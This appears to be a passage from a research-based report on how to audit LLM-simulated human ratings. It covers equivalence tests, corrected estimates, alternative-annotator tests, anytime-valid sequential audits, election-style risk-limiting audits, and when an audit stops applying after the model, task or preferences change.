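A narrow margin needs a large audit. With a margin of 2 points, even the balanced simulator could not pass until the auditor collected nearly 600 judgments, because the interval would be wider than the margin allows. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) makes the same point about simulated experiments. At a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, a human experiment with two equal groups needs more than about 136 people per group before any independent simulation can pass. At 0.10, it needs about 540 per group.

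The margin should depend on how much error the conclusion can withstand, but some researchers propose standard margins. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests 0.01 for answers on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be one percentage point here. That is far stricter than the developer needs, but too loose for a conclusion that rests on a lead of half a point. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) bases the margin on how much human raters differ from one another. This is more realistic, but errors as large as the usual differences between people may still overturn a conclusion.

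Researchers should also choose the margin before seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports, for each of its tests, the smallest margin that the result would have passed. Because these margins were chosen afterwards, the paper rightly treats them only as limits on how large the effect could be. It calls a result inconclusive when the limit is too wide to be useful, as in one test at 0.427 standard deviations.

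### What a simulator can pass without knowing anything

An equivalence test can be easy to pass when the true effect is small. Shao and colleagues reanalysed GPT-4's predictions of 156 effects from an archive of survey experiments. At a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, 58 predictions passed, but a fixed guess of "no effect" would also have passed on 42 of those 58. A simulator that produced only random noise around zero, with as much noise as GPT-4's predictions, would pass about 61 times on average.

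GPT-4's predictions were still informative. They passed for 16 effects where the guess of zero failed, while noise would be expected to do so for fewer than two. The comparison also shows the harm in choosing margins after seeing the predictions. When the researchers allowed a different margin for each effect, chosen this way, noise would be expected to beat the guess of zero on about 49 effects.

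Shao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate participants in two climate change experiments that told people how many others support or care about climate action. The model passed three of four equivalence tests on what people intended to do, but predicting zero effect would have passed all four. The information shifted real participants' beliefs about what other people think by 0.351 standard deviations, and simulated participants' beliefs by 0.065.

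The developer's case has a similar weakness. A simulator that tossed a coin for every conversation would give B about 50%, only a point from the true 49%. With a large enough audit, it would almost certainly pass at a margin of 6 points. Passing shows that the simulator's total is close to people's. An auditor who also wants to know whether its judgments depend on what happens in the conversations needs a separate test.

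### Replacing the simulator's figure

Under the fourth rule, the auditor reports the corrected estimate instead of deciding whether the simulator's 56% is good enough. The developer may claim that people prefer B only if the whole 95% interval is above 50%. If people do not prefer B, the chance of wrongly claiming that they do is at most about 2.5%, whatever the quality of the simulator.

In the worked example, the corrected share is 49%, with an interval of 45.7% to 52.3%. Because the interval includes 50%, the audit doesn't establish whether people prefer A or B. About 91% of random audits of this size would be similarly inconclusive, about 9% would correctly find that people prefer A, and about 0.5% would wrongly find that they prefer B. With the balanced simulator, the audit would confirm B's majority about 93% of the time.

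Showing that people prefer A would take far more judgments. For the interval from a typical draw to exclude 50%, the audit would need 2,460 judgments, which would cost $12,300. A much larger pool with the same rates of divergence would require about 3,300. Even then, the developer would have only an even chance of success, because half of all draws would give a higher estimate than the typical one. For an 80% chance, the audit would need about 4,000 of the 10,000 conversations.

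With a margin of 6 points, the equivalence test checks nearly the same thing as the corrected estimate, because the simulator overstates B by less than 6 points exactly when B's true share is above 50%. But a simulator that passes the equivalence test may still be several points off, so the corrected figure is the better one for the developer to publish.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed their test to decide whether a model can take the place of a human rater. It works as follows:

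1. At least three people judge the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
2. The auditor sets one person aside. For each item, the auditor checks whether the simulator or that person agrees better with the remaining people, counting a tie in favour of both.
3. The simulator beats that person if its success rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε, for the higher cost of human work. The recommended values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
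4. The auditor repeats this for each person, using a correction for multiple tests that keeps the expected share of false wins at 5% or less.
5. The simulator passes if it beats at least half of the people.

This improves on an agreement threshold because it compares the simulator with what people achieve. In experiments with six models and ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompting. But the result depends heavily on ε. All the models examined failed on nearly every dataset when ε was below 0.05, and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3.

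A model can also do well on the test by matching a common answer. When people rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources, they gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral was the only model whose scores were similarly lopsided, and the only one that clearly did well on consistency. Yet its summary ratings overall correlated at only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues propose reweighting the items in such cases.

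The lopsided simulator would pass, which is a more serious problem for the developer. Suppose three people each judge 100 conversations, which uses up the $1,500, and each departs from the majority view 20% of the time. The simulator departs from it only 9% of the time, so it usually agrees with the other raters better than the person it replaces does. With ε at 0.1, it passes more than 95% of the time.

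The simulator is closer to the majority than a typical rater is. But the rater's departures from the majority mostly cancel out, leaving B with 49.4% of the vote, while the simulator's mostly favour B and give it 56%. The test can therefore justify using the simulator as one more rater on a panel, but not a claim about B's total.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to datasets in which different people judged different items. The test repeatedly draws three human judgments per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement within the panel changes. The model passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than about 10%. In simulations with 200 items, the test accepted 98% of models that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate models.

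On real data, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. One dataset, of labelled photographs, had an independent answer key. On that dataset, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The lopsided simulator would pass this version too. Replacing one of three raters with it would raise the panel's agreement from about 0.36 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass by following the larger of two groups of raters who judge differently. If the model has to represent both groups, they recommend running the test separately in each.

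### How often each rule gets it right

These are the chances that each rule would accept the developer's conclusion:

| Rule | Lopsided simulator (conclusion false) | Balanced simulator (conclusion true) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% agreement, 300 judgments | 76% | 76% |
| No significant difference, 30 judgments | 98% | over 99% |
| No significant difference, 300 judgments | under 2% | 97% |
| Equivalence within 6 points, 300 judgments | 1% | 93% |
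| Corrected interval above 50%, 300 judgments | 0.5% | 93% |
| Alternative annotator test, 100 conversations with three raters | over 95% | over 95% |

The last row uses individual raters, and the others use the panel verdicts assumed in the worked example. The significance test does well with 300 judgments only because the lopsided simulator's error is large and the balanced one's is exactly zero. If a simulator overstated B by a harmless 2 points, the difference would nearly always be significant in an audit of 3,000 judgments.

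### Keep, correct, extend or withdraw

The equivalence test and the corrected estimate together can lead to four verdicts:

- Keep the conclusion if the interval for the gap lies inside the tolerance margin.
- Correct the conclusion if the simulator's figure is outside the margin but the corrected figure still supports a weaker version of the claim. Suppose the developer had claimed that 70% of people prefer B, with a margin of 3 points, and the audit found the same 7-point overstatement. The developer could still say that people prefer B, but the figure would be 63%.
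- Extend the audit if the corrected interval leaves the question open and an affordable number of further judgments could settle it.
- Withdraw the conclusion if the corrected interval contradicts it, or if the question is still open when the budget runs out.

In the worked example, the developer should withdraw the claim. Extending the audit would cost more than $10,000 for an even chance of showing that people prefer A, which is probably not worth it when people are so evenly divided. The developer can still report that B's share is about 49% and probably between 46% and 52%. That may be enough for a practical decision if, for example, B is much cheaper to run and the developer only needs to know that people like it about as much as A.

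A surprising result may also reflect mistakes by the human evaluators. In the system that Luo and Gao describe, reviewers examine the disagreements and then correct the human label, rewrite the guidelines or repair the simulated rater. But rechecking only the disagreements would bias the audit. When there are only two possible verdicts, changing the human verdict on a disputed conversation always makes it match the simulated rater's. The auditor should have reviewers recheck a random selection of agreements as well, without telling them which conversations were disputed.

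### Why repeated looking causes errors

Extending an audit after an unclear result raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a developer tests 300 judgments at the 5% level and, if the result is unclear, collects 300 more and tests all 600. Even if people were evenly divided between A and B, one of the two tests would show a significant preference about 8% of the time.

The chance of a false positive grows with each look at the data. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated tests of a fair coin after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests gave a false positive in 16.5% of trials. In a simulated school experiment with 100 looks, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found a false-positive rate of 37.6%. With unlimited data, the rate can reach 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains. An estimate fluctuates as data come in, and someone who stops at the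 first significant result stops when the estimate is at an extreme.

Anytime-valid tests keep the error rate below a fixed limit however often the auditor checks the results. One way to build such a test is as a series of bets. An auditor who wants to show that people prefer B starts with an imaginary $1 and bets 20% of the current total on B before each randomly drawn human judgment. The total grows by 20% if the person picks B and shrinks by 20% if the person picks A.

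If people prefer B no more than half the time, the total is not expected to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every judgment and declare that people prefer B as soon as it reaches $20. If people pick B 60% of the time, this typically takes about 150 judgments.

The auditor can also bet on corrected estimates, which use the simulator's verdicts. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) do this in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* to decide whether a new version of a model is better than the old one, worse, or the same within a tolerance. Their method, SOLD, runs four betting tests at once and stops when they support one of the three answers. The chance of a wrong answer stays below a level set in advance.

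Their work also shows that a design suited to a fixed budget can be poor for an audit with flexible stopping. Neyman allocation and similar rules rarely check items about which the simulator is confident. If the simulator turned out to be wrong about one of them, that item's large weight could wipe out the bettor's wealth, so every bet has to be small and the evidence builds slowly. In the experiments, Neyman allocation needed more human labels as the simulated judge became more accurate, from 93.3% to 99.9%. SOLD avoids this by checking each item with a probability at least proportional to the damage a wrong verdict could do.

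A sequential audit, which can stop at any point, may need more human labels than a fixed-size one. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* reports that its method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 points wide on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots. The next best method needed about 1,100. For a yes-or-no question, a conventional 95% interval of that width needs at most about 385 randomly drawn judgments, even without a simulator, but it is valid only if the auditor fixes the number in advance. Sequential audits are therefore most useful when the answer may be clear early or the developer can't say beforehand how many judgments the question will need.

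### What election audits do

Election officials face a similar problem when a machine has counted the votes and they can check only some paper ballots by hand. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) defines a risk-limiting audit as one with a large, preset minimum chance of leading to a full recount whenever that recount would show a different outcome. The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit won't lead to a full recount when the outcome is wrong.

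*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) carries out such audits with anytime-valid intervals. If a machine reports that Alice beat Bob, officials count each ballot for Alice as 1, each for Bob as 0 and each invalid ballot as ½. They draw ballots at random and update a lower limit for the average. If the limit rises above ½, they can confirm Alice's victory and stop. If it never does, they continue until they have counted every ballot and know the true result.

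The developer could treat B's reported majority in the same way. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit would have at least a 95% chance of continuing through all 10,000 conversations, at a cost of $50,000, and finding that people prefer B in only 4,900. The developer can't afford this, but can withdraw the claim if the budget runs out before the audit confirms it. The chance of confirming a false majority is then still at most 5%, but the developer may also have to withdraw a true claim when the majority is narrow.

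Election audits also show how to test a claim with several parts. To confirm several winners, officials test each winner against each loser at the same 5% level and stop when every test has succeeded. They need no correction for multiple tests, because if the reported outcome is wrong, at least one of those comparisons is false, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing its test. A developer can use the same rule to claim that people in every group prefer B, but still needs a correction when testing ten groups and announcing only the ones that pass.

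### Separate data for choosing and certifying

An auditor should not use the same human judgments to choose a simulator and to certify it. Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts and tests each on the same 300 audited conversations. If every prompt produced a simulator whose true gap was exactly at the tolerance margin, each simulator would have a 5% chance of passing. If their results were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Simulators built on the same model share many errors, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

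In Omar and colleagues' experiments, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with one standard prompting method, and in 95 when each model could use whichever of up to five methods worked best. Some prompts probably suited particular models better, but part of the increase may be luck, because extra attempts give a model more chances to pass.

Hullman and colleagues describe how Manning and Horton avoided this problem by splitting their sample in a study of simulated participants in economic games. They defined a complete set of possible scenarios, randomly drew some for people to play, and divided the drawn scenarios into two parts. They used one part to find the combination of prompts that best predicted how people played and the other to measure how accurate its predictions were. The second measurement is valid for the whole set of scenarios even if the model had memorised some of them.

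If the developer used 100 of the 300 judgments to choose a prompt and 200 to certify it, the standard error of B's share would rise from 1.7 points to about 2.1. If the chosen simulator fails and the developer rewrites the prompt again, the 200 judgments become tuning data and the next version needs a new sample. Sequential methods waste fewer judgments. SOLD can adjust its predictions after each human judgment, as long as each bet depends only on earlier judgments.

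### Three strategies for simulated people

The choice of rule is part of a wider dispute over what simulated judgments are for. Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies. In the first, validate-then-simulate, researchers show that a simulator matches people in one setting and then treat the two as interchangeable in related settings.

Supporters can point to some impressive matches, such as the 0.81 correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the human results in the archive that Shao and colleagues reanalysed. The strategy also has the largest potential benefits. It would let researchers study people who are hard to recruit or who lived in the past, and simulate experiments that would be unethical to run.

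Hullman and colleagues object that a simulator can simply replace people only if two conditions hold. First, the model must not have been trained on the scenarios being studied, which outsiders can rarely check for the commercial models that predict people best. Second, the simulator's errors must not change the quantity the researcher wants to estimate, and a researcher who could be sure of that would have little need for the simulation. Replying to a reader of *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about the paper, Hullman adds that the same problem arises when models rate texts. It therefore applies to the developer's simulator too.

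The objection is much weaker when the audit is an equivalence test on a random sample from the pool that the claim is about, because the audit then measures the relevant error directly, whatever the model was trained on. But the objection is very strong where no human data exist, which is where the strategy is supposed to help most.

The second strategy, simulate-then-validate, uses simulation only for exploration. Researchers simulate many possible studies, then run the most promising ones with people. Nobody has to trust the simulated results, and the simulations can reveal confusing instructions before anyone pays participants. But many effects in social science are small, so a slight bias in the simulator can lead researchers to pursue the wrong ones. In one set of experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, simulations predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two failures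 were among the smaller ones. The later human study will reveal when a predicted effect isn't real, but researchers will miss any real effect they dropped because it didn't appear in the simulation.

The third strategy, statistical calibration, combines simulated and human answers, as in the corrected estimate. It is the only one of the three that supports a confirmatory claim without assuming that the simulator is accurate. Critics can fairly object that it adds work and that its gains in precision have been small in studies of human behaviour. If researchers recruit a convenience sample, the correction may also fit only the kind of person who took part, unless they can model how those people differ from the rest.

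The developer can use two of these strategies in turn. They can compare early versions of B using cheap simulated ratings, since a mistake at that stage wastes only some development time. They need the corrected estimate to claim publicly that people prefer the final version to A.

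## How far a passed audit reaches

A random audit supports conclusions about the items it could have drawn. The developer's 300 conversations came from a pool of 10,000, all involving the same two assistants. One version of the simulator judged them, and people checked its verdicts at one point in time. Using the result for anything else requires a further assumption.

Some of these assumptions are mild. Suppose next month's conversations fall into the same three groups, but dialect conversations rise from 5% of the total to 15% and ordinary ones fall from 80% to 70%. If the simulator's average error within each group stays the same, the developer can reweight the gaps:

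0.70 × (−2.5) + 0.15 × (−20) + 0.15 × (−40) = −10.75 points

Reusing last month's correction of 7 points would leave B's share almost 4 points too high. But reweighting only works for groups the audit covered. If users could not send images last month, the audit provides no evidence about how the simulator judges conversations with images.

### New tasks

Hullman and colleagues take their two conditions for simply replacing people with a simulator from *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024).

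One condition is that the test items must not overlap with the model's training data in a way that inflates its score. Suppose a simulator agrees with people on 95% of the conversations in its training data and 80% of all others. If four-fifths of a public benchmark were in the training data, an audit on that benchmark would show 92% agreement. Agreement on the developer's private conversations, which were not in the training data, would be 80%.

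Such overlap is common. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When told to ignore everything after each bill's date, it still completed 330. These completions are better evidence of memorisation than GPT-4o's 91% accuracy at predicting which bills passed the House, because only 7.4% passed and always answering "no" would have been right 92.6% of the time.

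The other condition is that the simulator's errors must leave the estimated quantity unchanged, so a simulator can be safe for one question and unsafe for another, even on the same conversations. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model is safe for every question only if it reproduces the human measurement on every item. They also had five models label financial headlines as good or bad news, with nine prompts per model, and estimated how the labels related to stock returns. Changing the model or the prompt could reverse the estimated relationship.

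Random sampling deals with the overlap problem inside a known pool, because a random draw does not favour items that the model has memorised. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) used random sampling to test predictions about games that nobody had played. In each game, two players each choose a whole number and earn points for it, plus a possible bonus that depends on both choices. They defined 883,320 games by varying six features, such as the range of numbers and the rule for the bonus, then drew 1,500 at random and had about three people play each one.

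When its prompts described players who reason to different depths, GPT-4o gave the choices people made 1.54 times as much probability, on average, as it did without such prompts. Because the games people played were a random sample of a larger set, the confidence interval for this figure applies to the whole set, including the games nobody played.

Manning and Horton could use all the sampled games as a test because they had fixed the prompts months earlier, using fewer than 200 human choices from an older experiment. Hullman and colleagues incorrectly describe them as having split the sampled games.

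The method guarantees a trustworthy measurement of accuracy, but the accuracy itself may be low. The best prompts gave people's choices only 1.22 times as much probability as an even spread over all the permitted numbers would. The two ratios together imply that GPT-4o without those prompts did worse than the even spread. The result doesn't show how well the prompts would do in games outside the set, such as auctions.

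An auditor who wants to cover many tasks should sample many tasks, even if that leaves few judgments for each. Suppose the simulator's average error varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the gaps within a task vary about as much as in the worked example. Then 300 judgments give a standard error of 1.9 points if they are split evenly across 150 randomly drawn tasks, compared with 6.0 points if they are split evenly across three.

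### New interventions

Developers often want a simulator to predict how people will react to a change they have not yet made. A real experiment randomly assigns people to the old or new version, so the two groups are alike on average. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this similarity can break down when a language model simulates the users.

The model has only a few facts about the user it is playing, such as "a 30-year-old man", and infers the rest from the conversation. It may start playing a serious athlete if a health coach uses technical terms, or someone less active if another coach speaks more generally. Lin and colleagues call this user drift.

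For example, suppose expert users are satisfied 80% of the time and novices 50%, whichever assistant they talk to. If the model simulates an expert in 60% of conversations with assistant A and 30% of those with B, satisfaction will be 68% for A and 59% for B. The simulation shows a 9-point advantage for A, even though the choice of assistant doesn't affect anyone's satisfaction.

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues asked simulated users about things the experiment could not have changed, such as their race. In one test, an assistant praised or criticised a book, and the simulated user then said how likely they were to read it. Separate copies of the same user answered the background questions. Across several model families, the background answers differed depending on whether the assistant had praised or criticised the book.

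With 30 trials per condition, as most of the models had, chance alone would make the two sets of answers to an evenly split yes-or-no question differ by about 10 percentage points on average. It is more telling that the estimated effects of the experiments also changed as the researchers added details to the simulated users, then levelled off. Details relevant to the experiment usually reduced drift, but in the survey experiment, general details such as income and education initially increased it for several models. Lin and colleagues warn that no list of details can guarantee that drift is gone.

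A developer who has results from past experiments on people can try to correct for a simulator's errors by learning how simulated responses relate to human ones. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, show that this gives the right effect for a new experiment if two assumptions hold:

- **Surrogacy:** once we know the simulated response and the user's characteristics, knowing which version the user saw tells us nothing more about the human response. This fails if the new version adds a voice that people enjoy and the simulator reads only transcripts.
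- **Comparability:** simulated and human responses are related in the same way in the new experiment as in the old ones.

Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, from August 2026, tests this method on thousands of headline experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive. GPT-4o-mini predicted how often people would click on each headline. Its raw predictions recovered only 39% of the human effect. A straight-line correction still missed the human result by 3.8 standard errors, but more flexible machine-learning corrections came within sampling error of it.

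As Spotify acknowledges, this was an unusually easy case because every experiment compared short texts and measured clicks. The assumptions are much harder to defend for a new layout or pricing model, and nobody can verify them without testing the change on people. Coming within sampling error is also a weaker result than passing an equivalence test.

Recovering an effect across past experiments also does not show that a simulator can pick the right changes. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) examined 183 changes from the same archive. Their effects on an automated score and on people were so weakly related that, under his illustrative decision rule, all 183 needed a test on users.

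A simulated rater can reverse the apparent direction of an effect if it is less accurate on the new version than on the old one. Suppose 60% of the old assistant's answers are good and 65% of the new one's are. A rater that approves 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones approves 58% of the old assistant's answers. If it approves only 80% of good answers written in the new assistant's style, and still 10% of bad ones, it approves 55.5% of the new assistant's answers, so the better assistant appears worse.

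Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem in programs that language models had written to simulate processes such as loan applications. These programs do not imitate people's judgments, but they show how a simulator can match past records and still mishandle a change. In the loan records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. One program used a fixed time of one day instead of reading the recorded times, so it reproduced the records perfectly. For a hypothetical applicant who finished in one second, its predicted time was a day too late.

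Programs written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers to such questions. Requiring each program to reproduce the records left 207 of these wrong answers. Tests aimed at the specific change left 5, but also rejected some correct answers. One such test made a different applicant take an hour longer and checked whether the output changed.

An audit of A and B is also weak on anything that did not vary between them. If neither assistant ever asks clarifying questions, even a perfect audit result does not show how the simulator would judge an assistant that does. Before using the simulator on such an assistant, the developer should have people judge some conversations that contain clarifying questions.

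### New versions and later dates

A stable result from rerunning a simulator does not show that the audit still holds. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research centre's blog, describes a study by Steffen Jahn and three colleagues that shows why. They ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with people and with respondents simulated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

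The most elaborate method created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a full sample. Its results passed 86% of the checks for consistency between waves, compared with 87% for people and 59% for simply asking for a batch of respondents. The better methods made the simulations much more repeatable, but agreement with the human answers improved only slightly and stayed below 0.50, on a scale where 1 is best, under nearly every method.

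Three weeks is too short to show what happens when a company replaces its model. Ludwig and colleagues cite a study in which the same prompts to GPT-4o gave different results from month to month, with no announced update. Spotify warns that a correction learned today may be wrong in six months.

A new version of the simulator does not always require new human judgments, because people judged the conversations rather than the simulator. The developer can run the new version on all 10,000 conversations, compare its verdicts with the stored human verdicts on the 300 audited ones, and calculate a new correction. This is a valid random audit as long as nobody used the human verdicts to build or choose the new version.

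The stored verdicts are much less useful if the assistant changes, because they concern answers that users will no longer see. They can also go out of date if people's preferences change. Users who were impressed by long, detailed answers last year may find them tiresome now.

### Choosing systems that please the simulator

A simulator that is accurate on average can still overrate the system it ranks first by several points. Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of an assistant, and the versions' true approval rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. The simulator's errors average zero across versions and also have a standard deviation of 3 points. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the version with the highest simulated score will appear, on average, about 7.9 points better than the mean, but half of that lead will be simulator error. With 100 versions,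 the expected error in the top score rises from 4.0 points to 5.3.

The developer selects for quality and simulator error, because both raise the score. An audit of all the versions would correctly find an average error of zero, but the developer will release only the highest-scoring version.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested selection of this kind on small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight solutions in each of 12 rounds. Half of each solution's score came from tests visible to the selection process and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The two highest-scoring solutions served as examples for the next round. Gozel also ran hidden tests that did not affect selection.

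On one task, merging overlapping or touching intervals, 90 of 96 solutions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. In a second run, 93 did. The winning solution wrongly merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the interval from 3 to 4, and the judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for giving full marks.

Selection can't fully explain the problem. In the second run, only three of the 96 solutions didn't have it, so at least five of the first eight had it before any selection. The model writing the solutions and the model judging them probably shared a misunderstanding, which selection then preserved. On another task, 37 solutions had the problem in one run and 41 in the other, but both runs ended with correct code. The problem didn't appear on the other two tasks.

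Gozel then had the judge solve each task before seeing any solutions, and accept only solutions that matched its own. This removed the problem completely on the interval task, where the judge's solution was correct. On a task about reading durations, the judge's solution was wrong, and the number of bad solutions with high scores rose to 50 and 75. Having the judge solve a few tasks and checking its answers would have revealed this risk at very little cost.

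A task that depends on human preferences has no hidden test suite, so people have to judge the results. After using the simulator to choose a version, the developer should draw a new random sample of that version's conversations for them to judge. Human judgments collected before the choice do not measure how much the simulator's errors raised the chosen version's score.

### Using one simulator to audit another

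A developer who tries to save money by having people check a second simulator once, then letting it audit the first one indefinitely, would miss the errors that the two simulators share. In the worked example, the second simulator repeats half of the first one's 900 errors, so its audit would miss all 450.

Ludwig and colleagues reject the related idea of treating two models' labels as independent measurements of the same thing, because the models' training data overlap so much. Gozel's duration task shows the risk of using a model's own answer as the standard. In one run, the solutions received nearly perfect scores but passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests, exactly the same share as the judge's own faulty solution.

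The developer could use the 300 human judgments to correct the second simulator before relying on it. That correction is valid for the pool the judgments came from. Using it on next month's conversations again requires the comparability assumption, and whatever has changed may cause similar errors in both simulators.

The second simulator can still serve as an alarm. If the two simulators disagreed on 15% of conversations last month and disagree on 25% this month, something has changed and the developer should ask people to check. A steady 15% is less informative, because the simulators may be making the same new errors.

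### When to audit again

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues treat passes and failures differently when they reuse a simulation program. A failed test blocks later answers about the same kind of change, while a pass counts only for the records on which the program passed. An auditor of simulated judgments can follow a similar rule and assume that known faults persist until new evidence shows otherwise, but retest after any of these events:

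| Event | Use of the old human judgments | New human judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's model, prompt or settings change | Compare them with the new version's verdicts | None, if the pool is the same and nobody tuned the new version on them |
| Known groups change in size | Reweight the gaps | More from any group that has grown and had few judgments |
| A new kind of task or user appears | None for the new kind | A random sample of the new kind |
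| The assistant changes | Look for known faults | A random sample of its new conversations |
| The developer chooses a version by its simulated score | Look for known faults | A random sample of the winner's conversations |
| People's preferences may have changed | Compare them with new verdicts on the same conversations | A random sample of the old conversations, judged again |

Someone has to notice these events, and gradual changes are easy to miss. Schultzberg points out that the problem gets worse once a company trusts its automated scores enough to release some changes without testing them on users, because it then collects human results only for the uncertain cases. If high scores stop leading to satisfied users, the results of the remaining tests may not change.

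Schultzberg's remedy is to keep testing a random fraction of the changes that the company would otherwise release on the score alone. The developer in the worked example could similarly send 25 randomly chosen conversations to people each month, for $125. One month's judgments would measure the simulator's average gap with a standard error of about 6 points, so they would reveal only a large shift. After a year, the developer would have 300 judgments, and the standard error for the year's average would be about 1.7 points.
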